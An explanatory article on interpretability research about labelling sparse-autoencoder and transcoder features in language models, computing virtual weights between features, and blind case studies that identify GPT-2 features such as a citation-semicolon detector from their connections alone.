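# Explaining Language Model Features by Their Connections to Other Features

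## What is a feature, and how does it usually get its label?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out what computation a trained model performs from the numbers inside it. A large language model contains billions of these numbers, none of them written by hand, so many researchers work with a larger unit called a feature. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that ideally stands for one concept, such as informal French, the Golden Gate Bridge, or the ending of the word "can't". Researchers extract thousands or millions of features, and each has only a number until a person or a program gives it a short label.

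A feature's label usually comes from the passages of text in which the feature is active. A smaller body of work instead bases the label on the feature's connections to the parts of the model that feed into it and the parts it acts on. Both methods depend on how language models pass information along.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

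The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by reading the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it as the next token.

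Because layers only add to the residual stream, an early contribution can reach a later component directly, without passing through the layers in between. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers. Its embedding feeds straight into its unembedding, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every full-sized model has the same direct path, alongside the paths through its layers.

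### From neurons to features

Individual neurons are poor candidates for labels because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) call this polysemanticity in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and they name superposition as one hypothesised cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

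A two-dimensional example shows why this can work. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but five arrows can fit if they are spaced 72 degrees apart. If one arrow is active with strength 1, reading along a neighbouring arrow gives the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31, and a threshold of 0.5 removes this interference. This works when concepts are rare but fails when many arrows are active at once. In thousands of dimensions, far more directions can be nearly at right angles, and a transformer needs many of them. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream.

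If the concepts lie along directions, one needs a way to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on recorded activity from one place in the model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract features from a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the summary of that work, gives the scale: more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. In the notation of Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, lightly adapted, an SAE consists of two equations:

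f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the recorded activity vector, f the much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ the attempt to rebuild x from them. The b terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that typically under 1% of features are active on any one input.

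Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly it activates, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the reconstruction, scaled by that activation. Suppose the dot product of x (after the offset) with the encoder vector is 5 and the feature's bias is −2. The activation is then 3, and the feature adds three times its decoder vector to the reconstruction. If the dot product is 1, the sum is −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the feature is inactive.

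Researchers train an SAE to reconstruct x from a small number of active features. The training objective doesn't measure meaning, so they have to check afterwards whether feature 9,004 corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The same is true of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to imitate an MLP layer.

### Writing the label

The usual procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Researchers have since applied the same basic steps to SAE features.

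To label a feature, a researcher first runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation at every token, and keeps a sample of the passages in which it fired. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical sample: up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Each passage consists of the token on which the feature fired and at most 32 tokens before it. The weaker passages help avoid a label that fits only the feature's strongest activations.

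A second language model, the explainer, then receives the passages and a request for one sentence on what they have in common.

A label can be fluent but wrong, so it needs a score. In the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, a language model sees only the label and some text and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Other tests give the scoring model an easier task. Kim and colleagues use "detection", in which the model sorts passages by whether they activate the feature, and "fuzzing", in which it distinguishes passages with the activating tokens marked from passages with random tokens marked. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. Some groups deliberately use harder negative examples. In the *Massive Activations* recipe, some negatives are passages that activate a different feature with a similar decoder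 vector. That recipe also has two explainers test each other's labels.

This process is cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries of features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Newer systems let the explainer run experiments. In Han and colleagues' SAGE, GPT-5 reads ten passages that strongly activate the feature and proposes four possible explanations. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature. SAGE runs the model being studied on that sentence and uses the measured activation to accept, reject, or revise the explanation. This repeats until every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out. If several are accepted, the final label lists several meanings.

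In one of the study's cases, the extra work led to a narrower label. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and the study's baseline, labels feature 24625 of the model Qwen3-4b as English negative contractions with "n't". That is a reasonable reading of the passages, but when SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", the feature did not activate on either. SAGE concluded that the feature detects only the ending of "can't".

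Han and colleagues also measured how often a sentence written from the label drives the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the original ten passages. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, this success rate was 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.67 for SAGE's. The simulation score rose much less at that layer, from 0.52 to 0.68, and did not improve at layer 11 of Qwen3-4b. The larger gain is on the test that most resembles SAGE's own method, which improves labels by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. The sample was also small, with ten features from each of four layers per model.

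### What the passages leave out

Attention heads carry information forward from earlier positions, so a feature may fire at one token because of earlier ones. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual pipeline mainly for missing this. Its example is feature 619 in layer 12 of the model Gemma-2-2B, which fires on assorted entities with no clear common pattern. Tracing which earlier tokens had contributed through attention revealed words of reference such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". An explainer given only the tokens where the feature fires is unlikely to find this, and tends to fall back on labels like "variety of words on variety of topics".

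Even a label that scores well may fit only by coincidence. OpenAI warned that the explanations in its 2023 neuron work describe correlations without the mechanism behind them, and so could fail badly on text unlike the sample.

The passages also don't show what the feature does once it has fired. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences, and the passages would look the same either way. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. Together, its inputs and its effect suggest "trade war" or "bidding war". A label that an explainer writes from the inputs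 alone would miss the connection to war.

Researchers find out what a feature does by changing its activation and observing how the model's output changes. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes the feature's multiple of the decoder vector from the model's activity. Steering holds the activation at a chosen high value while the model writes. In the best-known case, recounted in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), steering Claude 3 Sonnet with its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature made the model mention the bridge in every response, which matches the feature's label.

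Natural language explanations often fail when tested by intervention. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues treated GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons as causal claims and tested them this way. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Neurons are polysemantic, as described above, so this result may not carry over to SAE features. Interventions also have weaknesses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that it is hard to find a steering strength that has an effect without making the text incoherent. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that steering a single transcoder feature rarely changes much, which they attribute to redundancy in the model. A feature may therefore have a function even if ablating it changes nothing, because other features may do the same thing.

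A feature's label also depends on the dataset and on the model that writes the explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that different datasets can produce inconsistent labels for one feature, and that a feature can count as "dead" merely because nothing in the chosen corpus activates it. They found activating inputs for some supposedly dead features in Gemma-2 by starting from the output tokens that the feature promotes. Kim and colleagues report that different language models often write contradictory explanations of the same feature. A first draft of a label can also miss the main pattern. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a feature whose first label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting and did not mention that the passages were in informal French.

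The overall figures for revised labels should be read with some caution. A revised label came out best for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the writer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each first draft was compared with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would still come out best 80% of the time. The French case is better evidence, because every revision there included what the first draft had left out.

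Kim and colleagues had three experts judge the features of one SAE with 16,384 entries. By the experts' totals, 45 to 51% of the features were "well explained". This range is rough because each expert classified only about 90 to 110 features by hand, and a classifier with poor accuracy extended those judgments to the rest. The experts agreed that the main source of failure was features that fire on passages with no visible common pattern, which better-written explanations could not fix. Kim and colleagues concede that some of these features may make sense only through their effect on the output, and their scheme has no category for such features.

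Such features are one reason to describe a feature by its connections instead. Tokens and earlier features influence it, and it influences later features, attention heads and output tokens. All of these interact by adding to the residual stream and reading from it, so the strength of a direct link is a fixed number, called the virtual weight, which can be computed from the model's weights without choosing a corpus. If the earlier features already have labels, those labels can be used to describe the later one. For OpenAI's neuron on periods, a strong link to output tokens with a capital letter would favour one reading, and a strong link to a later part of the model that counts sentences would favour the other.

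## How are the connections between features read from the weights?

The virtual weight between two parts of a transformer is the dot product of the vector the earlier part adds to the residual stream and the vector onto which the later part projects the stream. It exists only where no nonlinear step lies between the two parts, so two SAE features have no virtual weight between them when one influences the other through an MLP layer.

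### Why SAE features have no fixed link through an MLP layer

Suppose researchers train one SAE on the activity entering an MLP layer and another on that layer's output. A feature of the first SAE can influence a feature of the second only through the layer's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this influence as an activation times a gradient:

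z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

Here z is the activation of the earlier feature, z′ that of the later feature, and y the activity of the MLP layer. The gradient is the rate at which z′ changes with z. Its last factor, ∂y/∂z, varies from text to text, because a neuron's response to one feature depends on everything else in the stream.

The strength of a feature's connection to an MLP neuron can depend on the text. For example, a made-up neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 3), where a comes from a feature for Polish surnames and b from the rest of the residual stream. In a text where a is 1 and b is 0, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs zero and a small increase in a has no effect. In a text where a is 1 and b is 4, the sum is 2, and a small increase in a raises the output by the same amount. The surname feature's connection to this neuron therefore has strength 0 in the first text and 1 in the second. A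 real MLP layer has many such neurons, and an SAE feature usually combines a large share of them.

Researchers can still measure the link on one text, for instance by switching off the Polish surname feature and observing how the later feature changes. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that little follows from the result. On other texts, a feature for English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish surname feature might be active while the later feature is not. Averaging over many texts gives a single number, but it no longer describes how important the link is on any particular text.

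### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP layer. In Dunefsky and colleagues' version it consists of two equations:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The vector x is what the MLP layer receives, z(x) is the list of feature activations, and TC(x) approximates the layer's output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, except that its target is the MLP layer's output. A transcoder feature's encoder vector therefore reads the residual stream before the layer, and its decoder vector writes to the stream after it. The whole nonlinear step takes place inside the feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats SAEs as often sufficient for studying the residual stream but transcoders as essential for studying MLP layers.

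*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a transcoder's own ReLU does not bring the difficulty back, because the sparsity penalty makes the transcoder's units interpretable. A researcher can therefore stop at each unit and label it, and the ReLU then only determines whether a labeled feature is on. Ordinary neurons also have fixed incoming and outgoing weights, but they are too often polysemantic to be good places to stop.

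In two tests, transcoder features were at least as easy to label as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which kind each was. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model write and score the labels, and found a wider gap. On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active per token, transcoders scored 85.4% on fuzzing, and SAEs trained to reconstruct the MLP layer's output scored 74.6%.

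### The virtual weight between two features

With transcoders in place, the fixed link follows from a few lines of algebra. Take a downstream feature with encoder vector e and bias b. On a given token, its activation is

ReLU(e · x + b)

where x is the residual stream entering its MLP layer. Because x is a sum of earlier contributions, the dot product splits into one share for each. The share that comes from one earlier MLP layer is e · MLP(x′), with x′ the stream at that layer.

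If the transcoder for that layer is accurate enough, its output can take the place of the MLP output. The transcoder's output is a sum of decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. For an upstream feature with activation z and decoder vector d, the piece of the sum is z × d, and its dot product with e is

contribution = z × (d · e)

The activation z changes with the input, but the virtual weight, d · e, depends only on trained weights and so stays the same for every input. It is large and positive when the upstream feature writes in the direction that the downstream feature reads, and near zero when the two directions are almost at right angles.

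Ge and colleagues derived the same product and named the property "edge invariance". They explain that in practice, if an upstream feature was the main cause of a downstream feature firing on one text, and the upstream feature fires again on another, the downstream feature will probably fire there too, unless features with negative weights oppose it.

One matrix multiplication gives the virtual weights between every feature in one layer and every feature in another. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders with 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, that means 24,576 features per layer and about 600 million virtual weights per pair of layers. In practice, researchers look at the strongest few.

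### A worked example

Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Upstream feature A has decoder vector (2, 0, 1). Downstream feature D has encoder vector (1, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −6. The virtual weight from A to D is

(2 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 0.5) = 2.5

On some text, A fires with activation 4, and nothing else writes to the stream. A contributes 4 × 2.5 = 10 to D. Adding the bias of −6 gives 4, so D fires with activation 4.

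Now a different text also activates upstream feature B, whose decoder vector is (0, 3, 0). The virtual weight from B to D is 3 × −1 = −3, so with activation 2, B contributes −6. Adding A's contribution of 10 and the bias of −6 gives D a total of −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. D is now inactive, even though A's activation and its virtual weight of 2.5 are unchanged. With B at this activation, D would activate only if A's activation were above 4.8.

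Because a feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, it cannot detect some patterns in one step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with addition in *Circuit Tracing*. Suppose a feature receives a contribution from each of two numbers and should fire whenever they sum to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two sums use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, paired differently, so the combined total is the same for both pairs of sums. If the feature's total is above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the feature fires on a wrong sum.

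A model therefore needs intermediate features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that respond to particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9. The virtual weights show that the feature for 6 and 9 feeds into others that promote numbers ending in 5.

### Links to input and output tokens

The same dot product works at the two ends of the model, where the partners are tokens. The dot product of a token's embedding with a feature's encoder vector gives the direct effect of the token on the feature. Doing this for the whole vocabulary produces the feature's de-embedding:

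de-embedding = W_Eᵀ e

W_E is the model's embedding matrix. In the toy model, a token with embedding (3, 1, 0) has a score of 3 − 1 = 2 for feature D.

Dunefsky and colleagues computed the de-embedding of one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and most of them Polish. This list gave them a good guess at the feature's meaning without running the model on any text. The list covers only the direct path from token to feature. A token can also affect a feature in a later layer by first activating features in the layers between.

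At the output end, the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with each token's unembedding vector gives the logit projection:

logit projection = d · W_U

W_U is the unembedding matrix. A positive entry means that the feature directly raises that token's score whenever it fires, and multiplying the entry by the feature's activation gives the size of the effect on a particular text. Ameisen and colleagues find these lists more meaningful for features in later layers. Much of an early-layer feature's influence may pass through the many layers after it.

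The two token lists and the virtual weights are the raw material for labels, whether a person or a program writes them.

### The path through an attention head

The virtual weight connects features at the same token position. To influence a feature at a later token, an upstream feature needs an attention head to carry its information across. A head does two separate things. It assigns each earlier token a score that says how much to take from it, and it transforms what it takes with a fixed matrix, the output-value matrix W_OV. For a head h, a source token s and a downstream feature at token t, Dunefsky and colleagues give the contribution as

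score(t, s) × ((W_OVᵀ e) · x_s)

where x_s is the residual stream at the source token as the head receives it. The score depends on the text. The vector W_OVᵀ e does not, and it behaves like the encoder vector of a new feature located at the source token. Researchers can compute its de-embedding, or take its dot product with the decoder vectors of earlier transcoder features, exactly as before.

In the toy model, suppose a head copies the third number of a vector into the first place and discards the rest. Feature A's decoder vector (2, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0) after the head, and its dot product with D's encoder vector is 1. If A fires at 4 on an earlier token and the head gives that token a score of 0.5, A contributes 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2 to D. If the score is 0, A contributes nothing. A and D have a fixed weight of 2.5 when they are on the same token, and another fixed weight for each head that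 might connect them.

Dunefsky and colleagues applied all of these readings to a behaviour of GPT-2 small that other researchers had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with a year later than 37. The features most relevant to the task, in the transcoder for MLP layer 10, received their information through head 1 of layer 9. The features in the lowest MLP layer with the strongest fixed links through that head had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The logit projections showed that a feature raised the logits of years later than those that most strongly activated it and lowered the logits of earlier ones.

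On a specific prompt, Ameisen and colleagues combine the same-position link with the links through heads. They sum over every route from the upstream feature to the downstream one that stays in the stream or passes through one or more heads. The route with no head gives the virtual weight. They leave out routes through another feature, since that feature may or may not fire, and instead count this influence as indirect and follow it one link at a time.

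### Cross-layer and skip transcoders

Many models repeat a computation. A feature for Copenhagen in one layer may activate a nearly identical feature in the next, and so on up the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven such links when each layer had its own transcoder. Their cross-layer transcoder merges the chain by letting one feature write to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. For layer ℓ, with a_k standing for the activations of the features in layer k, it computes

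a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU returns its input if the input exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

A feature now has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and its virtual weight to a downstream feature adds up those that reach the stream in time:

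virtual weight = (sum of the decoder vectors for the layers from the upstream feature's own up to the one just before the downstream feature's) · e

Suppose feature A is in layer 1 and writes (2, 0, 1) to layer 1, (0, 1, 0) to layer 2 and (1, 0, 0) to layer 3. Feature D is in layer 3 and reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP output is added, so only A's vectors for layers 1 and 2 count. Their sum is (2, 1, 1), and the virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

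Merging shortens the explanation. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But merging also hides part of the process. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version doesn't show this reinforcement, so if the original model works that way, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

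Paulo and colleagues modified the transcoder in another direction. Their skip transcoder adds a matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, which removes the need for a sparsity penalty. The skip matrix handles the linear part of the MLP layer's behaviour. In Pythia-160M with k = 32, replacing the MLP layer with the plain transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, while replacing it with the skip version raised the loss by 0.73%. Labels for the skip version's features scored slightly higher.

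If an MLP layer with a skip transcoder lies between an upstream and a downstream feature, the skip matrix W_skip adds to their connection by passing along some of what the upstream feature writes. The additional weight is e · (W_skip d), which is also fixed. A skip matrix that multiplied every vector by 0.1 would add 0.25 to the weight of 2.5 between A and D. The decoder-encoder products alone omit this part of the connection. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of the skip matrix to future work.

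### What the fixed number leaves out

Before each MLP and attention layer, the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the stream's size at that token. The virtual weight doesn't include this factor. In the worked example, a factor of 0.5 would cut A's contribution from 10 to 5, too little to outweigh D's bias of −6. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the factor as a constant, estimated from the ratio of the stream's length before and after normalization, and Ameisen and colleagues fix it at its value on the prompt under study. Since the factor is the same for all of a feature's inputs at one token, it doesn't change which upstream feature contributes most there, but it can change whether the downstream feature fires.

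The derivation also assumes that the transcoder reproduces the MLP layer, which it does only approximately. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 21.7%. The researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which feed into features but have no explanation. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

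Even an accurate transcoder may compute its output differently from the MLP layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all activations. They were rare in early layers. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features matched the way the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input, and the remaining features mostly did not.

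The remaining features also vary more when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. Among 32,000 features in one dictionary, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The pattern is weaker in a dictionary of one million, where 22,000 features had a match and fewer than half of these were neuron features. A virtual weight between two neuron features probably has a counterpart in the original model, while one between two other features may describe only the transcoder from a particular training run. Those other features can still be useful detectors. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the best neuron in almost none.

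The third omission is attention patterns. A head's fixed matrix determines what it carries between tokens, but the readings above take as given which tokens it attends to. For example, in the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the method of Ameisen and colleagues traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". Ge and colleagues write a head's attention score for two tokens as a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, in which every pair has a constant coefficient. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, which makes the coefficients much harder to survey than virtual weights.

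A virtual weight exists between any two features in different layers, including pairs that never fire on the same token. If A fires only in French poetry and D only in computer code, their weight of 2.5 has no effect on the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model connect features that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Such links are one sign of interference weights, which are connections that exist only because so many features share the same stream. A large negative weight may matter even if the two features never fire together, because the upstream feature may be what keeps the downstream one from firing.

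## Can a person identify a feature from its connections alone?

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used connections to explain a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron in this network takes input from a small patch of the picture, so its link to an earlier neuron is a grid of weights, one for each position in the patch. The car neuron is connected to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its weights favor windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can work out from this arrangement that the later one detects cars.

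In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and it has no separate car detector. The connections of these neurons are much harder to read because each weight may belong to any of a neuron's meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine one by one.

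Connections were also only part of their evidence. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in the same network really detect curves, and three rest on connections. The weights from earlier neurons amount to a method for detecting curves, the later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals, and weights that the researchers set by hand to follow the same method behave much like the originals. The other four come from images that activate the neurons. A researcher who has seen those images already knows what to look for in the weights.

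### The rules of a blind case study

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether connections could identify a feature that nobody had looked at. They picked features at random from the transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the ninth of the model's 12 layers, and tried to work out what each one responds to before reading any text that activates it. They called these attempts blind case studies and set three rules:

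- The analyst may not see the tokens of any prompt, and refers to prompts and tokens only by number.
- The analyst may run the model on the hidden prompts and see which features fire, how strongly, and how much each contributes to the feature under study.
- The analyst may use anything computed from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

The first rule guards against confirmation bias. A feature in layer 8 could connect to nearly 200,000 features in the earlier transcoders, and a list of its strongest links will usually contain something to support any reasonable guess. Someone who has just read ten passages full of citations will notice a link to semicolons and may ignore a link to the word "election". In a blind study, the analyst has to settle on a description before reading the passages, which can then show that it is wrong.

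Under the second rule, the analyst works from the contributions on a real prompt as well as the weights. The contributions show which few of the many possible links mattered on that prompt, and the analyst then uses the weights to find out what the features at the other end of those links detect. An earlier project, *Case Studies in Reverse Engineering Sparse Autoencoder*, combined the two sources in a similar way for SAE features in models with one or two layers. It had no transcoders, so it had to approximate each MLP layer with a linear function that was accurate only near a particular input.

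### Feature 355, step by step

In the study they describe in most detail, Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on 12,800 prompts and found 11 on which feature 355 had an activation above 11. They started with prompt 5701, where the feature had an activation of 11.91 on token 37. The paths that contributed most to this activation began at token 37 and at several earlier tokens, including 31, 35 and 36.

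At token 37, two features from layer 0 contributed strongly. The top entries in both de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. A feature from layer 6 also contributed through this token, and its strongest fixed links from layer 0 included the same two features. The researchers concluded that token 37 was a semicolon.

The other contributions reached token 37 through attention heads. At token 36, the top de-embedding entries of the active layer 0 feature were years such as 1973, 1971 and 1967. At token 31, the top entry was an opening bracket. At token 35, the contributor was a layer 6 feature, so the researchers again looked at its strongest fixed links from layer 0. These came from one feature for name endings such as "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz", and another for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. The researchers interpreted the layer 6 feature as a surname detector.

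The hidden text now appeared to be an opening bracket, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon, which looked like an academic citation. The researchers tried a second prompt to see whether the pattern held. The semicolon feature was again among the top contributors. They ignored the paths through it because they already understood them, and found an opening bracket eight tokens before the end and a year just before the end.

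On this prompt, the year information came through a different attention head. The head from the first prompt now carried a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer".

They hypothesized that feature 355 fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations, then read the passages. Prompt 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the feature fired on the first semicolon. All the top passages were related to the hypothesis.

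Many of the passages had a comma before the year, which the analysis had not identified. To test whether it mattered, the researchers ran the model on "(Leisman, 1976;" and "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.48 with the comma and 12.13 without it, so the label did not need to mention the comma. When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the two activations were 4.86 and 4.91. The comma again made little difference, but the feature activated less than half as strongly.

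The token numbers suggest that the researchers mistook the comma for a surname. The appendix to their paper lists a layer 0 feature for "P" at token 32, one for "ck" at token 34 and one for years at token 36. Only the comma separates "ck" from the year in "(Poeck, 1969;", so token 35 was probably the comma. The surname feature in layer 6 could still fire there if an attention head had carried the name forward. The mistake didn't affect the final label, but a deep feature may describe earlier text instead of the token on which it fires, so it doesn't reliably identify that token.

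### How the nine studies turned out

The fragments "P" and "ck" also show a weakness in the rules. MLP layer 0 has very little context, and most of its transcoder features respond to single tokens. An analyst who can see which of these features are active on a hidden prompt can often reconstruct much of the prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues therefore added a restricted version of the study. The analyst may look up which layer 0 features have the strongest fixed links to a later feature, but may not see how active any layer 0 feature was on a particular prompt.

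The paper's appendix contains nine case studies, of which two followed the ordinary rules and seven were restricted. The main text gives the total as nine in one place and eight in another, with six of the eight restricted. Dunefsky and colleagues judged that five studies succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. One of the five successes concerns a feature described as largely uninterpretable, which leaves four clear identifications.

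The easiest feature to identify fires on the word "All". Its largest contribution, 3.5, came from a feature on the same token with a strong link to "All" in layer 0. The largest from any earlier token was 0.23. The researchers guessed that the feature ignores context, and the passages confirmed it.

Identifying a feature for interviews took more judgment. Its links at the final token led to "interview", "interviewed" and "Transcript", and those at earlier tokens led to "In", "said" and "allegedly". The researchers guessed that the feature fires on phrases like "said in an interview", and the passages matched this guess with no notable exceptions. But the same searches turned up "gest", "sector" and "election". The researchers left these out of the label, though someone with less experience of the model might have tried to include them.

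Several of the other guesses identified the right topic but got its scope wrong. For example, the researchers guessed that feature 9030 fires on biology as a subject of study, but it also fires on other sciences, such as chemistry and psychology.

The researchers guessed too broadly for feature 235. Its main upstream feature had strong links to layer 0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so they expected feature 235 to fire on past-tense synonyms of "to catch". In the top passages, it fired only on forms of "caught". A positive link means that a token pushes a feature towards firing, but the push may be too weak to get the feature past its threshold.

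The passages for feature 235 also showed a grammatical condition that the blind analysis had missed, which is that "caught" was always a participle. The feature's activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction. Even a careful analyst who used only the transcoders' connections would have had trouble finding it. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they did find weak contributions from the word "was".

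Dunefsky and colleagues describe feature 479 at length because their attempt to identify it failed. They studied three of the six prompts on which its activation was above 10. On the first, the connections led to "estimated", "total" and "be". On the second, they suggested the phrase "with an estimated length", and on the third, "with an estimated annual revenue". The researchers finally guessed that the feature fires on phrases like "with a total estimated…".

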